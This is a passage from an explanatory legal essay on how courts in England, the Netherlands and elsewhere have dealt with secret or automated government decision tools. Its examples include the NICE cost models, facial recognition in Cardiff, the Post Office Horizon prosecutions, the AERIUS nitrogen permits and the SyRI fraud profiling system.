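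Eisai and its partner Pfizer said in a press release on PR Newswire that the model contained "four significant errors", while NICE's chief executive spoke of "minor changes to the model" (Pharmafile's *NICE defies pressure and keeps restrictions on Alzheimer's*). The models had contained real mistakes for years, but after correction the drug was still far too expensive for mild disease by NICE's usual standard, and NICE kept its guidance unchanged. It later reversed its position on mild disease, citing new evidence and a new model (Scrip's *NICE U-turn on Alzheimer's guidance*), so the reversal does not show that the old errors had determined the original decision.

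A person with a read-only copy might have spotted some of these faults, but could not easily have found out how much they mattered. That required a working copy and took more than two years, from the start of the lawsuit to the Sheffield report.

Longworth and Wailoo checked only whether the models did what NICE's committee had been told they did, so an unreasonable assumption would have passed if the committee had knowingly accepted it. In some places, even with full access to the software, they could not tell what the committee had wanted. For example, the models added a small benefit for carers of treated patients, but the documents did not make clear whether carers of untreated patients should receive it too.

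### When somebody else owns the data

Servier, another drug company, tried to use the *Eisai* ruling to obtain NICE's model of osteoporosis treatments. The model relied on Professor John Kanis's unpublished equations for predicting fractures, which he had given in confidence to the modeller, Matthew Stevenson. Stevenson said that anyone with even a read-only copy of the model could work out the equations from its results. NICE had not shown the model to its own committee, whose recommendations depended on it.

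NICE asked Kanis in 2008 to let it release the data. He offered access to a related tool for predicting fractures, but would not lift the duty of confidence. NICE's reply was lost in the post, and he complained in a medical journal that he was still waiting for an answer. By the time of the hearing, neither Kanis nor Stevenson could find his copy of the confidentiality agreement.

Servier argued that after *Eisai*, confidentiality could never justify withholding a model. Mr Justice Holman rejected this rule as too broad, because fairness depends on the circumstances and NICE had not promised confidentiality in *Eisai*. He also thought that a public body could not break such a promise, except perhaps if a court clearly ordered it to. The Houston judge's solution to this kind of problem was to stop using the secret calculation. NICE's chairman argued that refusing all confidential evidence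 would harm patients, since much of what is known about a new drug may be unpublished.

### The legal aid calculator

*Ames*, decided in 2018, concerned the fees that the Legal Aid Agency offered barristers for defending a man in a criminal case. The agency had set the offer using what it called a calculator, which it refused to disclose. The defendant's side could see the sum but could not check how the agency had arrived at it.

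The High Court called the refusal "untenable" and held the offer invalid. It found that the calculator was "a very important part" of the decision and that the agency plainly owed a duty of transparency about it (quoted in Maxwell and Tomlinson, 2020). The court faulted the agency for secrecy, which does not show whether the fee was too low. The agency could in principle disclose the calculator and make the same offer again.

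The Court of Appeal had taken a similar approach in *Savva* (2010), which concerned a London council's mathematical tool for setting personal care budgets. It held that the council's duty to give reasons included explaining the tool, and accepted that this would take some effort. Disabled people in London were therefore entitled to the kind of explanation that Idaho was refusing to give at about the same time.

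In these cases the claimant already knew that a calculation existed, and the authority had it. Maxwell and Tomlinson hope that judges will extend the same principles to automated systems generally. They quote an earlier judgment on secret policies: "it is the antithesis of good government to keep it in a departmental drawer". But they list poor record-keeping as one reason so little is known about government software, because officials may have moved on or may never have kept the records.

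### Facial recognition in Cardiff

South Wales Police used cameras and software to compare the faces of people in public places with a watchlist. When the software found a likely match, an officer compared the two images before anyone approached the person. The software almost immediately deleted the data of people it did not match. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged its use in Cardiff in 2017 and 2018. He could see the police van, but he received no decision or reasons and could not see how the software compared faces.

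The High Court dismissed his claim in 2019. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal allowed his appeal, partly because the rules gave officers too much freedom to choose whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. It also held that the police had breached their equality duty, which requires public authorities to consider how their actions may affect people of different races and sexes. The police had never taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software made more mistakes with some groups than with others.

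Facial recognition software can misidentify women and people from ethnic minorities more often if developers train it on too few images of them. Bridges's expert could not say whether the police's software had this problem, because he did not have the training data. The manufacturer would not release the details because it regarded them as commercially sensitive. The judges thought this understandable, but held that the manufacturer's secrecy did not excuse the police from meeting their own legal duty.

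The police had figures on the alerts the software raised. Suppose it wrongly flagged ten women and ten men. The error rates would be equal if equal numbers of women and men had walked past, but if 1,000 women and 4,000 men had, a woman was four times as likely as a man to be wrongly flagged. The police could not compare these rates because the software had, for good privacy reasons, deleted the data on everyone it had not flagged.

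Neither the duty of candour nor an order for disclosure could fill these gaps, because the police could not disclose information they had never obtained or no longer had. Bridges succeeded because the equality duty made it unlawful for the police not to find out whether the software was biased. He did not have to prove that it was, and after nearly three years the judgment left that question open.

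### Visa ratings and suspected sham marriages

The Home Office's visa streaming tool rated applications for entry visas red, amber or green by supposed risk, based partly on nationality. Applicants saw the decision but not the rating. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a campaign group, brought a judicial review with the help of Foxglove, a legal organisation. They argued that the tool discriminated and that its results fed back into it. If officials examined applicants from one country more harshly, they would refuse more of them, and the refusals would make that nationality look riskier.

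In August 2020 the Home Office agreed, without accepting the allegations, to stop using the tool and redesign it. The claimants got what they most wanted without the delay and risk of a full hearing. But no judge ruled on how much weight nationality had carried, whether the alleged loop had operated, or how many people had been refused because of their rating.

Another Home Office tool shows how hard it can be even to bring a claim. The tool helps decide which couples the department should investigate for a suspected sham marriage. According to an article from the Legal Action Group, the Public Law Project, a legal charity, made a series of freedom of information requests about it between 2020 and 2022. An official equality assessment revealed that the tool used eight criteria, but the Home Office disclosed only two, the couple's age difference and shared travel. The Home Office took nearly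 eight months to answer one request for an internal review. Its answer revealed that the tool was a *random forest*, a machine-learning model that combines the results of many decision trees, and that officials were concerned about bias in the training data.

When the charity wrote to threaten legal action in early 2023, it learned that the tool now used six criteria. The Home Office did not explain when or why it had changed them, or whether the six included the two already known. It also said that officials had been reviewing every high-risk case by hand since at least the end of 2021, which the earlier documents had not made clear. The system had changed during the three years or so that the charity spent learning about it. The couples might receive a letter about an investigation that did not indicate that software had played a part.

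### How an official can hide a program's influence

*Automation bias* is people's tendency to accept a computer's output too readily and to overlook evidence against it. It makes human officials a less reliable safeguard than they appear. In *Bridges*, the police pointed out that an officer checked each match, but this did not satisfy the Court of Appeal, because people also make mistakes, particularly in identifying faces.

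The program can affect a decision even if the official thinks carefully. Suppose two visa applicants each have an unexplained deposit in their bank statements, and the program rates one red and the other green. The official spends half an hour on the red file, finds the deposit, and refuses the visa. He approves the green file after five minutes without noticing the deposit. His refusal letter truthfully gives the deposit as the reason. A judge could check the letter against the file and find nothing wrong, although the applicant would have received her visa if the program had rated her green.

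The official may sincerely say that he made up his own mind, and cross-examination would probably not change his account. The rating's influence can be detected only by comparing many files with different ratings. Even then, a high refusal rate for red files may mean that the tool identified weaker applications, that officials looked harder for faults in them, or both.

Courts have some experience with officials who defer too much to other people. Sales mentions a 1992 case in which the Home Secretary had acted as a "rubber stamp" for other people's advice. He suggests that judges should ask whether the official considered how accurate the program was in live use, whether its factors had a justifiable link to the decision, and which relevant facts it left out. A claimant's lawyer could ask for this information without seeing any code. An official who has no answers has probably not meaningfully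 supervised the program. But good answers would not rule out the kind of influence in the visa example, where the official used his own judgment on a file that the tool had flagged as suspect.

### The rights in Article 22C

Since February 2026, Article 22C of the UK GDPR, Britain's main data protection law, has given people rights over significant decisions that use their personal data and involve no meaningful human input. A decision is *significant* if it has a legal or similarly serious effect on the person. The organisation must give the person information about the decision and let her make representations, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

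This information could lead to a judicial review by a claimant who would otherwise not have known that a computer had refused her. She may also be able to get an obvious error corrected without going to court, by using her right to make representations. However, Article 22C does not expressly entitle her to the code or to a test of the system. Data protection law entitles people in some cases to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. Tomlinson and colleagues noted in 2020 that scholars disagreed about whether this included an explanation of why the system had reached a particular result.

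The largest group left out is people whose cases an official decided with a program's help. The hypothetical benefit claimant in the first section is one of them, because an official read her letter and signed the refusal. She could argue that his involvement was not meaningful, but the department holds the evidence about how he used the score. The department also first judges whether Article 22C applies, and if it finds his role meaningful, it need not tell her anything under the article.

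A rating that only selects someone for investigation may also fall outside the article if the selection does not count as a significant decision. The police follow separate data protection rules for law enforcement, which have their own safeguards for automated decisions. The article protects only individuals, so companies such as Eisai cannot rely on it.

### Seven predictions about evidence

In 2020, Tomlinson and colleagues predicted seven ways automated decisions would change the evidence in judicial review. Sales discussed most of them in his November 2025 lecture.

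| Prediction in 2020 | Sales in 2025 | Disputes since |
|---|---|---|
| Documents from a system's design will matter more | Agrees, and adds that claimants will struggle to collect them in time | The judges in *Bridges* found fault with the police's data protection assessment; an equality assessment revealed how many criteria the marriage tool used |
| Claimants will need new techniques, such as sending a system many test queries | Agrees | Neither *Bridges* nor the inquiries into the marriage tool relied on such a test |
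| Claimants will use data protection law to get information | Does not discuss this | The Public Law Project used freedom of information requests; Article 22C is new |
| Claimants will test how far existing legal principles can force disclosure | Suggests disclosing code to a restricted group, and candour before a claim | *Bridges* succeeded on the equality duty without disclosure of the training data |
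| Courts will need more experts | Agrees, and expects some cross-examination | Bridges used an expert, who lacked the data he needed |
| Courts will have to clarify who must prove what | Would make the authority explain a system that shows signs of a wider fault | The Supreme Court set a demanding test for challenges to whole policies in 2021 |
| Some procedures, such as the time limit, will need to change | Wants judges to extend time more readily | The basic limit was still three months when Sales spoke |

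The agreement between Sales and the 2020 article is weaker evidence than it looks, because Sales cites the article and follows it closely in places, and the article drew on a lecture he gave in 2019. The disputes are better evidence, but there are few of them. They most clearly support the prediction about design documents. As Tomlinson and colleagues acknowledged, these documents describe what officials intended a system to do, which may differ from what it does.

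Sending test queries would address that limitation but is hard to do with government software. Researchers can test a public website by running many searches and comparing the results, but submitting invented visa applications would be unlawful, and the Home Office would not disclose the ratings they received. Outsiders are therefore likely to need the authority's cooperation or a court order to run the most useful tests.

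The most important question may be what a claimant must prove. Tomlinson and colleagues asked whether a claimant would have to show that an entire system was flawed. In *A* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a policy is unlawful if it can be seen from the outset that it will lead to unlawful treatment in a material and identifiable number of cases. The court rejected a broader test of unacceptable risk of unfairness, partly because judges are poorly equipped for the statistics it might require. Sales, who co-wrote the judgment, warns against using the broader test for software.

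A rule like Robodebt's income averaging could probably fail the stricter test, because anyone can tell in advance whom it will treat wrongly. A risk score that is somewhat less accurate for one group is harder to challenge, because the evidence against it is statistical. Sales suggests that the authority should have to explain such a system, which would help. He notes that courts already draw adverse conclusions when a party fails to call a witness who could explain the facts. He also mentions a duty to make reasonable inquiries into the risk of bias. A claimant may have to overcome the presumption that computers work properly, which was at issue in the Post Office Horizon cases.

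Sales is more cautious about what should happen after a claimant wins. If a program has made thousands of similar decisions over several years, a ruling in one case may cast doubt on all of them. He suggests that judges may need to give the authority time to repair an expensive and generally effective system so that it doesn't have to scrap it. That would limit the disruption, but people whom the system had wrongly refused might have to wait for the repair, and many would be well past the three-month limit for bringing their own claims.

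## The Post Office Horizon cases and the presumption that computers work

From 1999 the Post Office used figures from an accounting system called Horizon to prosecute hundreds of people who ran or worked in its branches, and it sued others for debt. These cases were criminal trials and contract claims, not judicial reviews, but they are relevant because the courts missed the software's faults for years despite having stronger tools than judicial review normally offers. Those tools included live witnesses and a prosecutor's duty to disclose evidence that might help the defence.

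### How Horizon created a false debt

The Post Office is a state-owned company, and self-employed subpostmasters run most of its branches under contract. Horizon, which Fujitsu supplied, recorded each transaction and calculated how much cash and stock a branch should have. If a subpostmaster counted less than that, the Post Office treated the difference as a shortfall and expected her to repay it.

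Theft or wrong change can cause a shortfall, but Horizon could also cause one by recording the wrong figure when the cash in the till was right. Mr Justice Fraser (2019), in *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*, examined a bug named after Dalmellington, a Scottish town whose subpostmistress also served a smaller outreach branch. In October 2015 she took £8,000 to the outreach branch in a sealed pouch and scanned its barcode. Horizon added £8,000 to the branch's recorded cash and printed a receipt, but the screen did not close, so she pressed Enter again. Horizon eventually recorded the same pouch four times. The branch had received £8,000 but its account showed £32,000, so she appeared to owe £24,000.

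Fujitsu then searched its records and found 112 duplicated deliveries at 88 branches over five years. Staff had corrected 108 of them at the time, probably because this bug left a contradiction in the accounts, with one pouch leaving the main branch and several arriving at the other. Even so, nobody had traced the duplicates to a bug until she complained. When a shortfall left no such contradiction, a subpostmaster's only evidence of an error was the cash she held, and the Post Office accused her of taking the missing money.

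A subpostmaster could ring a helpline about a shortfall, but she had to submit an account to go on trading. Some who could not pay the shortfall declared cash they did not have so that they could open the next morning. The Post Office could then charge them with false accounting, even if no money had ever been missing.

### The presumption and the rule before it

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 allowed a computer's output as evidence in a criminal trial only if the party relying on it proved that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking that improper use had made it inaccurate. That party also had to prove that the computer had been operating properly or that any fault had not affected the output. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repeal in 1997, and Parliament repealed the section in 1999. Judges have since presumed that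 a computer was working correctly. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that this presumption is rebuttable. If the defence shows that the software may have malfunctioned, the prosecution must prove that it did not.

The Commission relied partly on the view that most computer errors are either immediately obvious or caused by someone entering the wrong data, but the Dalmellington bug was neither. Computer Weekly's *Court rule that fuelled Post Office's prosecution rampage* reports that the Post Office supported the change when the Commission consulted on it in 1995, calling section 69 "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint".

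The presumption did not formally change the burden of proof, since a jury still had to be sure that the defendant had stolen. But the Post Office could prove a loss by producing a Horizon printout, and the defendant then had to suggest what was wrong with the program without the records of past faults, which Fujitsu held. Computer Weekly reported a complaint from a parliamentary debate that the side with access had no matching responsibility to reveal what might be unreliable. A defendant could ask the judge to order disclosure, but IALS's *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020), written for the ministry, noted that judges often refuse such orders. Like a claimant in judicial review, the defendant needed some evidence of a fault before she could get the records that might prove one.

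It is less clear that section 69 would have saved her. In *Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords held that the prosecution could satisfy it without a computer expert, by calling someone familiar with how the computer worked, in that case a store detective. For years after the section was repealed, Fujitsu's standard witness statements still used its wording to assure courts that the computer had been operating properly. The Post Office could probably have met the old test with the same assurance.

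An earlier prosecution supports the same conclusion. In 1998, while section 69 was still in force, a court convicted Patricia Owen of stealing £6,000 from a branch that used Capture, the Post Office's previous accounting software. Forensic investigators later found a "reasonable likelihood" that Capture had caused shortfalls (Flinders, *UK government risks 'perpetuating' Post Office injustice through response to Capture appeals*). The body that investigates possible miscarriages of justice sent Owen's case to the Court of Appeal in October 2025, 22 years after her death. The Post Office opposed the appeal, and nobody has yet established that Capture caused the loss in her branch.

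### Castleton and Misra

Lee Castleton ran a branch in Bridlington and repeatedly rang the helpline about shortfalls he could not explain. The Post Office sued him for about £25,000. He had no lawyer at the trial in December 2006. The judge held that, because Castleton had signed the accounts, he had to prove them wrong. Castleton could not do this without knowing how Horizon had produced them. The judge concluded that Horizon had been working properly and that Castleton or his staff must have caused the losses. Castleton also had to pay the Post Office's costs of about £321,000, which bankrupted him.

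Seema Misra had much more help when a jury at Guildford Crown Court tried her in October 2010 for stealing about £74,000 from her branch in West Byfleet, south-west of London. She had a computer expert and a barrister who could cross-examine the Fujitsu engineer who testified for the prosecution. The defence expert knew of one bug that could make a transfer of cash between two tills in the same branch appear twice. The engineer answered that Fujitsu had fixed it and that nothing showed it had affected Misra's branch.

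Her expert had some of her branch's transaction data but not Fujitsu's log of known errors. He could suggest ways Horizon might go wrong but could not say which had occurred elsewhere. Fujitsu had documented another bug only weeks before the trial, and neither it nor the Post Office told the defence. That bug affected a newer version of Horizon, so it cannot have caused Misra's shortfall, but the jury might have trusted Horizon less had it known that Fujitsu was still finding accounting faults in the system. The jury convicted her, and the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison while she was pregnant.

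Cross-examination failed here because the barrister did not know what to ask. The form of the trial also worked against the defendant, because the jury had to decide only whether one woman had stolen from one branch, and she had already admitted false accounting to cover the shortfalls. She might have done that to hide a theft, or because she was honest and faced a false debt.

### What 555 claimants could find out

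The Post Office had admitted to some bugs before the group lawsuit. In 2013 it told Second Sight, the forensic accountants it had hired to investigate complaints, about two bugs that had affected 76 branches, but it maintained that Horizon was reliable overall. In the same month as that disclosure, a barrister warned the Post Office that its Fujitsu expert had not told courts about bugs he knew of. Convicted subpostmasters learned of that advice only in 2020.

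*Bates v Post Office* was a civil claim by 555 people under a *group litigation order*, which lets a court manage many similar claims together. A senior judge made the order on 22 March 2017 (Fraser, 2018, *Judgment (No.2)*). Each claim might eventually have needed its own trial, but the court could first decide the questions that the claimants had in common. According to the Post Office's *Summary of the Common Issues Judgment*, there were 23 such questions about their contracts. In his 2018 judgment, Fraser refused the Post Office's request to strike out parts of the claimants' evidence. In March 2019 he decided the 23 questions, largely in the claimants' favour, and he held a separate trial on Horizon.

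In the Horizon trial, Fraser had to decide whether bugs could create shortfalls, whether they had done so, and who could alter a branch's accounts. He did not have to decide whether any particular claimant was honest. Entries in Fujitsu's error log about other branches were now plainly relevant, so the claimants had a much better argument for seeing the log than Misra had had. The Post Office at first disputed that the log was relevant and said that it belonged to Fujitsu. The claimants eventually obtained thousands of entries and the support records showing how engineers had handled individual faults.

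The claimants' expert, Jason Coyne, searched these records. He and the Post Office's expert, Robert Worden, drew up a list of 29 suspected bugs, and Worden accepted that there was strong evidence for a number of them. Their remaining disagreement was partly statistical. Worden argued that Horizon had produced so many correct accounts that a bug was very unlikely to explain any one claimant's loss.

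Fraser rejected this, and a simplified example shows one weakness in it. Suppose Horizon produces a million monthly accounts, of which 1,000 show a large shortfall that nobody can explain, and bugs caused 300 of those shortfalls. The chance that a bug distorted an account is 0.03% for an account picked at random, but 30% for one with an unexplained shortfall. The claimants had joined the case over such shortfalls, so they were not a random sample of subpostmasters.

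Cross-examination also worked better than it had at Guildford. The Post Office had long denied that anyone could change a branch's accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, testified that he and his colleagues had done so. A Fujitsu manager disputed Roll's account, then had to correct his own statement. The claimants' barristers could question Fujitsu's staff using internal records, which Misra's barrister could not do.

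In his judgment of 16 December 2019, Fraser found that bugs had caused shortfalls in branch accounts many times. He held that the original version of Horizon, which the Post Office used until 2010, was "not remotely robust", and that its replacement was better but still had many bugs in its early years. He compared the Post Office's insistence that Horizon had not caused the losses to maintaining that the earth is flat. Green, Donnelly and colleagues (2020), in *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation*, concluded from the case that a party needs a realistic case with carefully prepared expert and factual evidence. They had represented the claimants, but the judgment supports their conclusion.

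The two sides had settled for £57.75 million just before the judgment, so no court decided which bug, if any, had caused each claimant's shortfall. After paying their lawyers and the investors who had funded the case, the claimants received only about £12 million, or roughly £22,000 each. *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* (Hyde, 2026) describes how these costs reduced the settlement. Lord Beamish, a Labour peer who campaigned for the subpostmasters, has said the Post Office spent more than £100 million on its defence. The claimants could bring the case only by pooling their claims and finding investors willing to risk money on the result.

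### The convictions

Legal Cheek's *Government considers ending 'computer is right' rule following Horizon scandal* (2025) reports more than 900 wrongful prosecutions. The Post Office brought about 700 of them as a private prosecutor, and public prosecutors brought most of the others. According to Computer Weekly, courts convicted an average of six subpostmasters or staff a year before Horizon, and the number rose by 766% after it was introduced, which implies about 52 a year.

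An increase of that size should have prompted someone to test the software. But a new accounting system that caught hidden theft would also have raised the number of convictions, and the Post Office could interpret the increase that way. The courts were badly placed to see the pattern because each heard a single case, often with a guilty plea.

On 23 April 2021, in *Hamilton*, the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's. It found that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability properly or to disclose what it knew, and that this made the prosecutions an abuse of the court's process. It upheld three other convictions because Horizon's figures had not been essential to them. By 2024, more than 100 appeals had succeeded. In May 2024, a few months after a television drama had made the subpostmasters famous, Parliament quashed about 900 convictions at once.

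Parliament quashed the convictions more than four years after Fraser's judgment and about 25 years after the Post Office introduced Horizon. Because Parliament did not examine the evidence in each case, nobody can tell from the number of quashed convictions how many defendants had lost money to a bug, to their own mistakes or to a thief.

### Whether to replace the presumption

In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked lawyers and computer experts whether the presumption was still fit for purpose. It proposed to limit any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of a fraud-detection program, and to exclude evidence that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs. The ministry also proposed to exclude breathalyser readings, although a breathalyser calculates its result from a measurement and can get it wrong. It probably did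 so for the practical reason that there are so many driving cases.

The previous government had also used the volume of cases as an argument in April 2024, saying that almost all criminal cases relied on computer evidence to some extent, so a change could impede prosecutors and cause long delays. Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, replied that evidence so widespread could hardly remain above the law (Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*). Legal Cheek noted that the ministry also cautioned that new evidence rules would not stop a prosecutor from deliberately withholding material. This is the better objection, since the Post Office already had a duty to disclose Horizon's known faults and did not comply.

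The main argument for reform is that the prosecution should have to prove that the computer was working, instead of the accused having to prove that it was not. Jo Hamilton, the former subpostmistress after whom the 2021 appeal is named, made this argument in Computer Weekly's *Government calls for expert views on computer evidence*. The prosecution chose to rely on the software, and it can usually get the records more cheaply. Such a rule might also have given the Post Office a reason to ask Fujitsu awkward questions before charging anyone. Computer Weekly reported that Stephen Mason, a retired barrister and longtime campaigner against the presumption, wanted a regularly updated code of practice for judges and lawyers.

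Peers tried to change the law through the Victims and Courts Bill. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed bringing back section 69, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). She withdrew that amendment and proposed a more selective one in March. It would have abolished the presumption but admitted computer evidence that nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge. In other cases, the court would have had to be reasonably satisfied that the evidence was reliable.

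This version largely answers the worry about delay, because most defendants have no reason to dispute the time on a text message. Lord Keen, speaking for the Conservatives, said that the presumption now clearly needed to be removed (Parallel Parliament). Lord Arbuthnot, another longstanding supporter of the subpostmasters, told the House that the minister, Baroness Levitt, had sent him a comparison with other countries. In France, digital evidence must be shown to be reliable and unaltered, and in Germany, systems must meet formal test protocols. He observed that the criminal courts in both countries continued to function.

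Arbuthnot had the impression that Levitt intended to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts run their cases, and Chakrabarti withdrew the second amendment as well (Parallel Parliament). In September 2026 the ministry's page still showed no response to the call for evidence, which had closed 17 months earlier. Fraser, who now sits in the Court of Appeal, has said that a flexible approach is needed because software is becoming more complex.

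Kidron asked how a person harmed by a glitch could make her case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence (Parallel Parliament). Any new rule will have to solve this problem. If a defendant can trigger a check merely by denying the computer's figure, many guilty people will do so. If she must first identify a likely fault, she faces the same difficulty Misra did. A possible compromise is to require the prosecution to hand over the log of known errors whenever its case depends mainly on a program's output. This would take little effort where a log exists, but it would reveal only the faults that someone had already recorded.

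Changes to the criminal rules would also leave out people like Castleton, whom the Post Office sued in a civil court. Arbuthnot asked the minister to take up the Civil Procedure Rules too, which also govern judicial review.

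## Secret models before Dutch and European Union courts

Seema Misra had to suggest what was wrong with Horizon before she could get the records that might have helped her show it. In 2017 the highest Dutch court for most disputes with the government took the opposite approach to AERIUS, a program that informed nitrogen permits, by requiring ministers to publish its data and assumptions before anyone asked. In 2020 another Dutch court struck down a law on profiling people for welfare fraud, although the judges never saw the risk model. For eight years, however, Dutch courts upheld ruinous repayment demands against parents on childcare benefit, and a regulator rather than a court established that a risk model had used their nationality.

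### How AERIUS informed nitrogen permits

Livestock manure gives off ammonia, and traffic and industry give off nitrogen oxides. Nitrogen from both settles on land, often far from its source, and damages habitats that need poor soil, such as raised bog. According to the government's programme, 118 of the 162 Dutch nature areas under EU protection were receiving too much nitrogen. EU law allows a permit only if the authority is certain that a project will not harm such an area. Each project therefore needed a complex and expensive assessment, and permits for farms, roads and houses had stalled.

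In July 2015 the government introduced a six-year nitrogen programme. Officials forecast how much less nitrogen would settle on each area, then let new projects use up part of the expected reduction. For example, they planned to cut farm ammonia by 6.4 kilotonnes a year and offered half of that cut to new projects. An authority could then grant a permit by citing the programme's overall assessment.

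Authorities had to use AERIUS to calculate how much nitrogen each project would add, in moles per hectare per year (a mole of nitrogen weighs 14 grams). An increase of up to 0.05 moles needed neither a permit nor a notification. For an increase between 0.05 and 1 mole, the applicant normally only had to notify the authorities. An increase above 1 mole needed a permit. These amounts are tiny compared with the average of 1,830 moles (about 26 kilograms) that settled on each Dutch hectare in 2012. But by the end of 2016, people had applied for 4,299 permits and submitted 3,103 notifications.

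In December 2015 the province of Noord-Brabant granted permits to six farms near two protected bogs. One permit let a poultry farmer keep 30,152 breeding birds, which would add as much as 1.85 moles of nitrogen per hectare to one of the bogs each year. Werkgroep Behoud de Peel, a conservation group, appealed against all six permits.

The group had access to AERIUS itself. A printout for a permit application, published by Provincie Gelderland (2017), shows the nitrogen effects on each protected area and includes an invitation to import the file into the calculator and change the entries. Eisai had to go to court to get a model it could rerun with different entries, and the Houston teachers never got one. But rerunning AERIUS would only repeat the assumptions that the ministers had built into the programme, and the group could not see where many of those came from.

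The national public health and environment institute, RIVM, found that the AERIUS software processed emissions and modelled their spread correctly, but that the government had not justified some policy decisions about which emission figures to use. RIVM also supplied the nitrogen maps the programme relied on, so it wasn't a fully independent judge of the software. Its criticism of the policy decisions is stronger evidence than its approval of the software, and the court found similar gaps.

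### Why the judges saw an unequal contest

In *Uitspraak 201600614/1/R2* (2017), its ruling of 17 May, the administrative law division of the Raad van State (Council of State) accepted that a six-year programme has to rely on assumptions and safety margins. It also saw an advantage in assessing all the projects together. But a partly automated decision was a "black box" to an opponent who could not see the choices, data and assumptions behind it. She could not check how the authority had reached its decision, while the authority could rely on the result.

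The government had decided that increases of up to 0.05 moles were harmless even when added together, and said it had calculations to prove it. Because the data files were large and complex, officials explained the calculations orally at a meeting in July 2016. Staff from the ministry, RIVM and the foundation that advises the court on environmental questions attended, but nobody had invited the conservation group. The slides from the meeting did not contain the calculations. The judges held that the group could not assess the calculations, and added that the court could not either.

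To prevent this inequality, the court required the ministers responsible for the programme to publish the choices, data and assumptions in full, in time and on their own initiative, in a form that outsiders could use. An opponent should be able to examine the material, or hire someone to do so, and dispute it with reasons. The judges also needed it to decide whether the permits were lawful.

The claimants in Idaho and in the English cost-model case got access by suing. The Dutch duty applies earlier, which helps someone who has only a few weeks to decide whether she has a case. She also doesn't need to know what to ask for. Benhadi (2019), in *Geautomatiseerde besluitvorming in het omgevingsrecht*, complained that legal journals had discussed the nitrogen rulings at length but overlooked this duty. By then, the Dutch Supreme Court had applied similar reasoning to computer valuations of homes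 for property tax.

### What the ministers had left out

The court went through the programme's assumptions and listed what the ministers still had to explain or release.

| What the programme assumed | What outsiders could not check |
|---|---|
| Nitrogen would keep falling under existing policies | Why, when the ammonia in the air had not fallen since 2000 |
| Basing forecasts on economic growth of 2.5% a year left a safety buffer | What growth officials really expected, and so how large the buffer was |
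| New farm measures would cut ammonia by at least 6.4 kilotonnes a year | Why the margin below the forecast cut of 13.4 kilotonnes was enough, and whether every protected area would benefit |
| Yearly monitoring would let officials correct their course | How, when results came up to 23 months late and did not show which measure had worked |
| Increases of up to 0.05 moles were harmless in total | The calculations themselves |
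| Farms that closed would make room for new projects | Whether officials had also counted room that closing farms had already passed on to other farms |
| Existing farms could grow within their permits without upsetting the forecast | How much unused capacity those permits contained |

The first assumption mattered most, because existing policies accounted for about four-fifths of the reduction that officials expected by 2030. By official estimates, Dutch ammonia emissions had fallen by almost 70% since 1990. But measurements of ammonia in the air had stopped falling around 2000 and seemed to be rising. If the measurements were the better guide, the government was allowing more emissions than the actual decline left room for. The province replied that the forecast took this discrepancy into account, but the documents did not show how.

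The conservation group found this contradiction by comparing the forecast with published measurements, so it did not need the code. The judges rejected some of its other arguments. It cited an inspection report which found that 59% of farms with air scrubbers, devices that remove ammonia from barn air, were breaking the rules on using them, but the judges thought that new rules on electronic monitoring addressed this. They also saw no reason to think that the forecast of 2.5% growth was too low.

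The court had found that the assumptions lacked support, not that they were false. It expected that the ministers could repair the programme and left the six permits in force while it put other questions to the EU's Court of Justice. In May 2019, after receiving the answers, the Council of State ended the programme because EU law did not allow authorities to grant permits based on future improvements that were still uncertain. This reason had little to do with secrecy. By then the farms had held their permits for more than three years, and the judges had not had to decide how accurate the forecasts were.

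### Profiling for welfare fraud

SyRI, short for *Systeem Risico Indicatie*, was a Dutch system for linking government records to find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Two or more public bodies, such as a municipality and the tax administration, could ask the social affairs minister to run it. The law allowed it to use 17 kinds of data, including records of work, fines, property and housing. If the system flagged someone as an increased risk, the minister sent the bodies a *risk report*, which meant that the person was worth investigating.

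The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) traces SyRI back to earlier projects. From 2005, officials in 65 municipalities compared welfare recipients' living arrangements with their water consumption. A man who says he lives alone but uses enough water for three people may have an undeclared partner or a leaking toilet. After the data protection regulator criticised this project, investigators moved the work into a separate environment that officials called the "black box". They used SyRI or its forerunners in 22 projects between 2008 and 2014, and 19 of the 21 completed projects targeted particular neighbourhoods. Officials launched five more projects, two of them in Rotterdam, after Parliament gave SyRI a legal basis.

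A resident could ask whether the register of risk reports contained her name, but nobody told her unless she asked. The minister could keep a report for no more than two years, so someone who did not ask in that time might never learn why an inspector had visited her.

In March 2018 several civil rights groups and two writers sued the state, and a trade union federation joined them. They brought a systemic challenge, which is directed at a whole scheme instead of one decision made under it, so none of them had to show that SyRI had flagged them. They argued that the legislation violated the right to respect for private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

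### Ruling against a system because nobody can verify it

The state would not disclose SyRI's risk model or its indicators, because people who knew them could adapt their behaviour. As a result, the judges could not determine even what kind of system SyRI was. The claimants described a dragnet that might use data mining and self-learning software, while the state described a fairly simple comparison of records. The judges had no independent information to check the state's account against.

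The judges could still decide the case because Article 8 requires a government that interferes with private life to justify the interference, and the court must find a fair balance between the public benefit and the intrusion. They accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, and said that a state adopting new technology has a special responsibility to get this balance right. On 5 February 2020 they held that the use of SyRI was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable" and that the legislation therefore had no binding effect. Human Rights Watch (2020), which welcomed the result, reported that the judges were not persuaded that the authorities needed to hide how the model worked.

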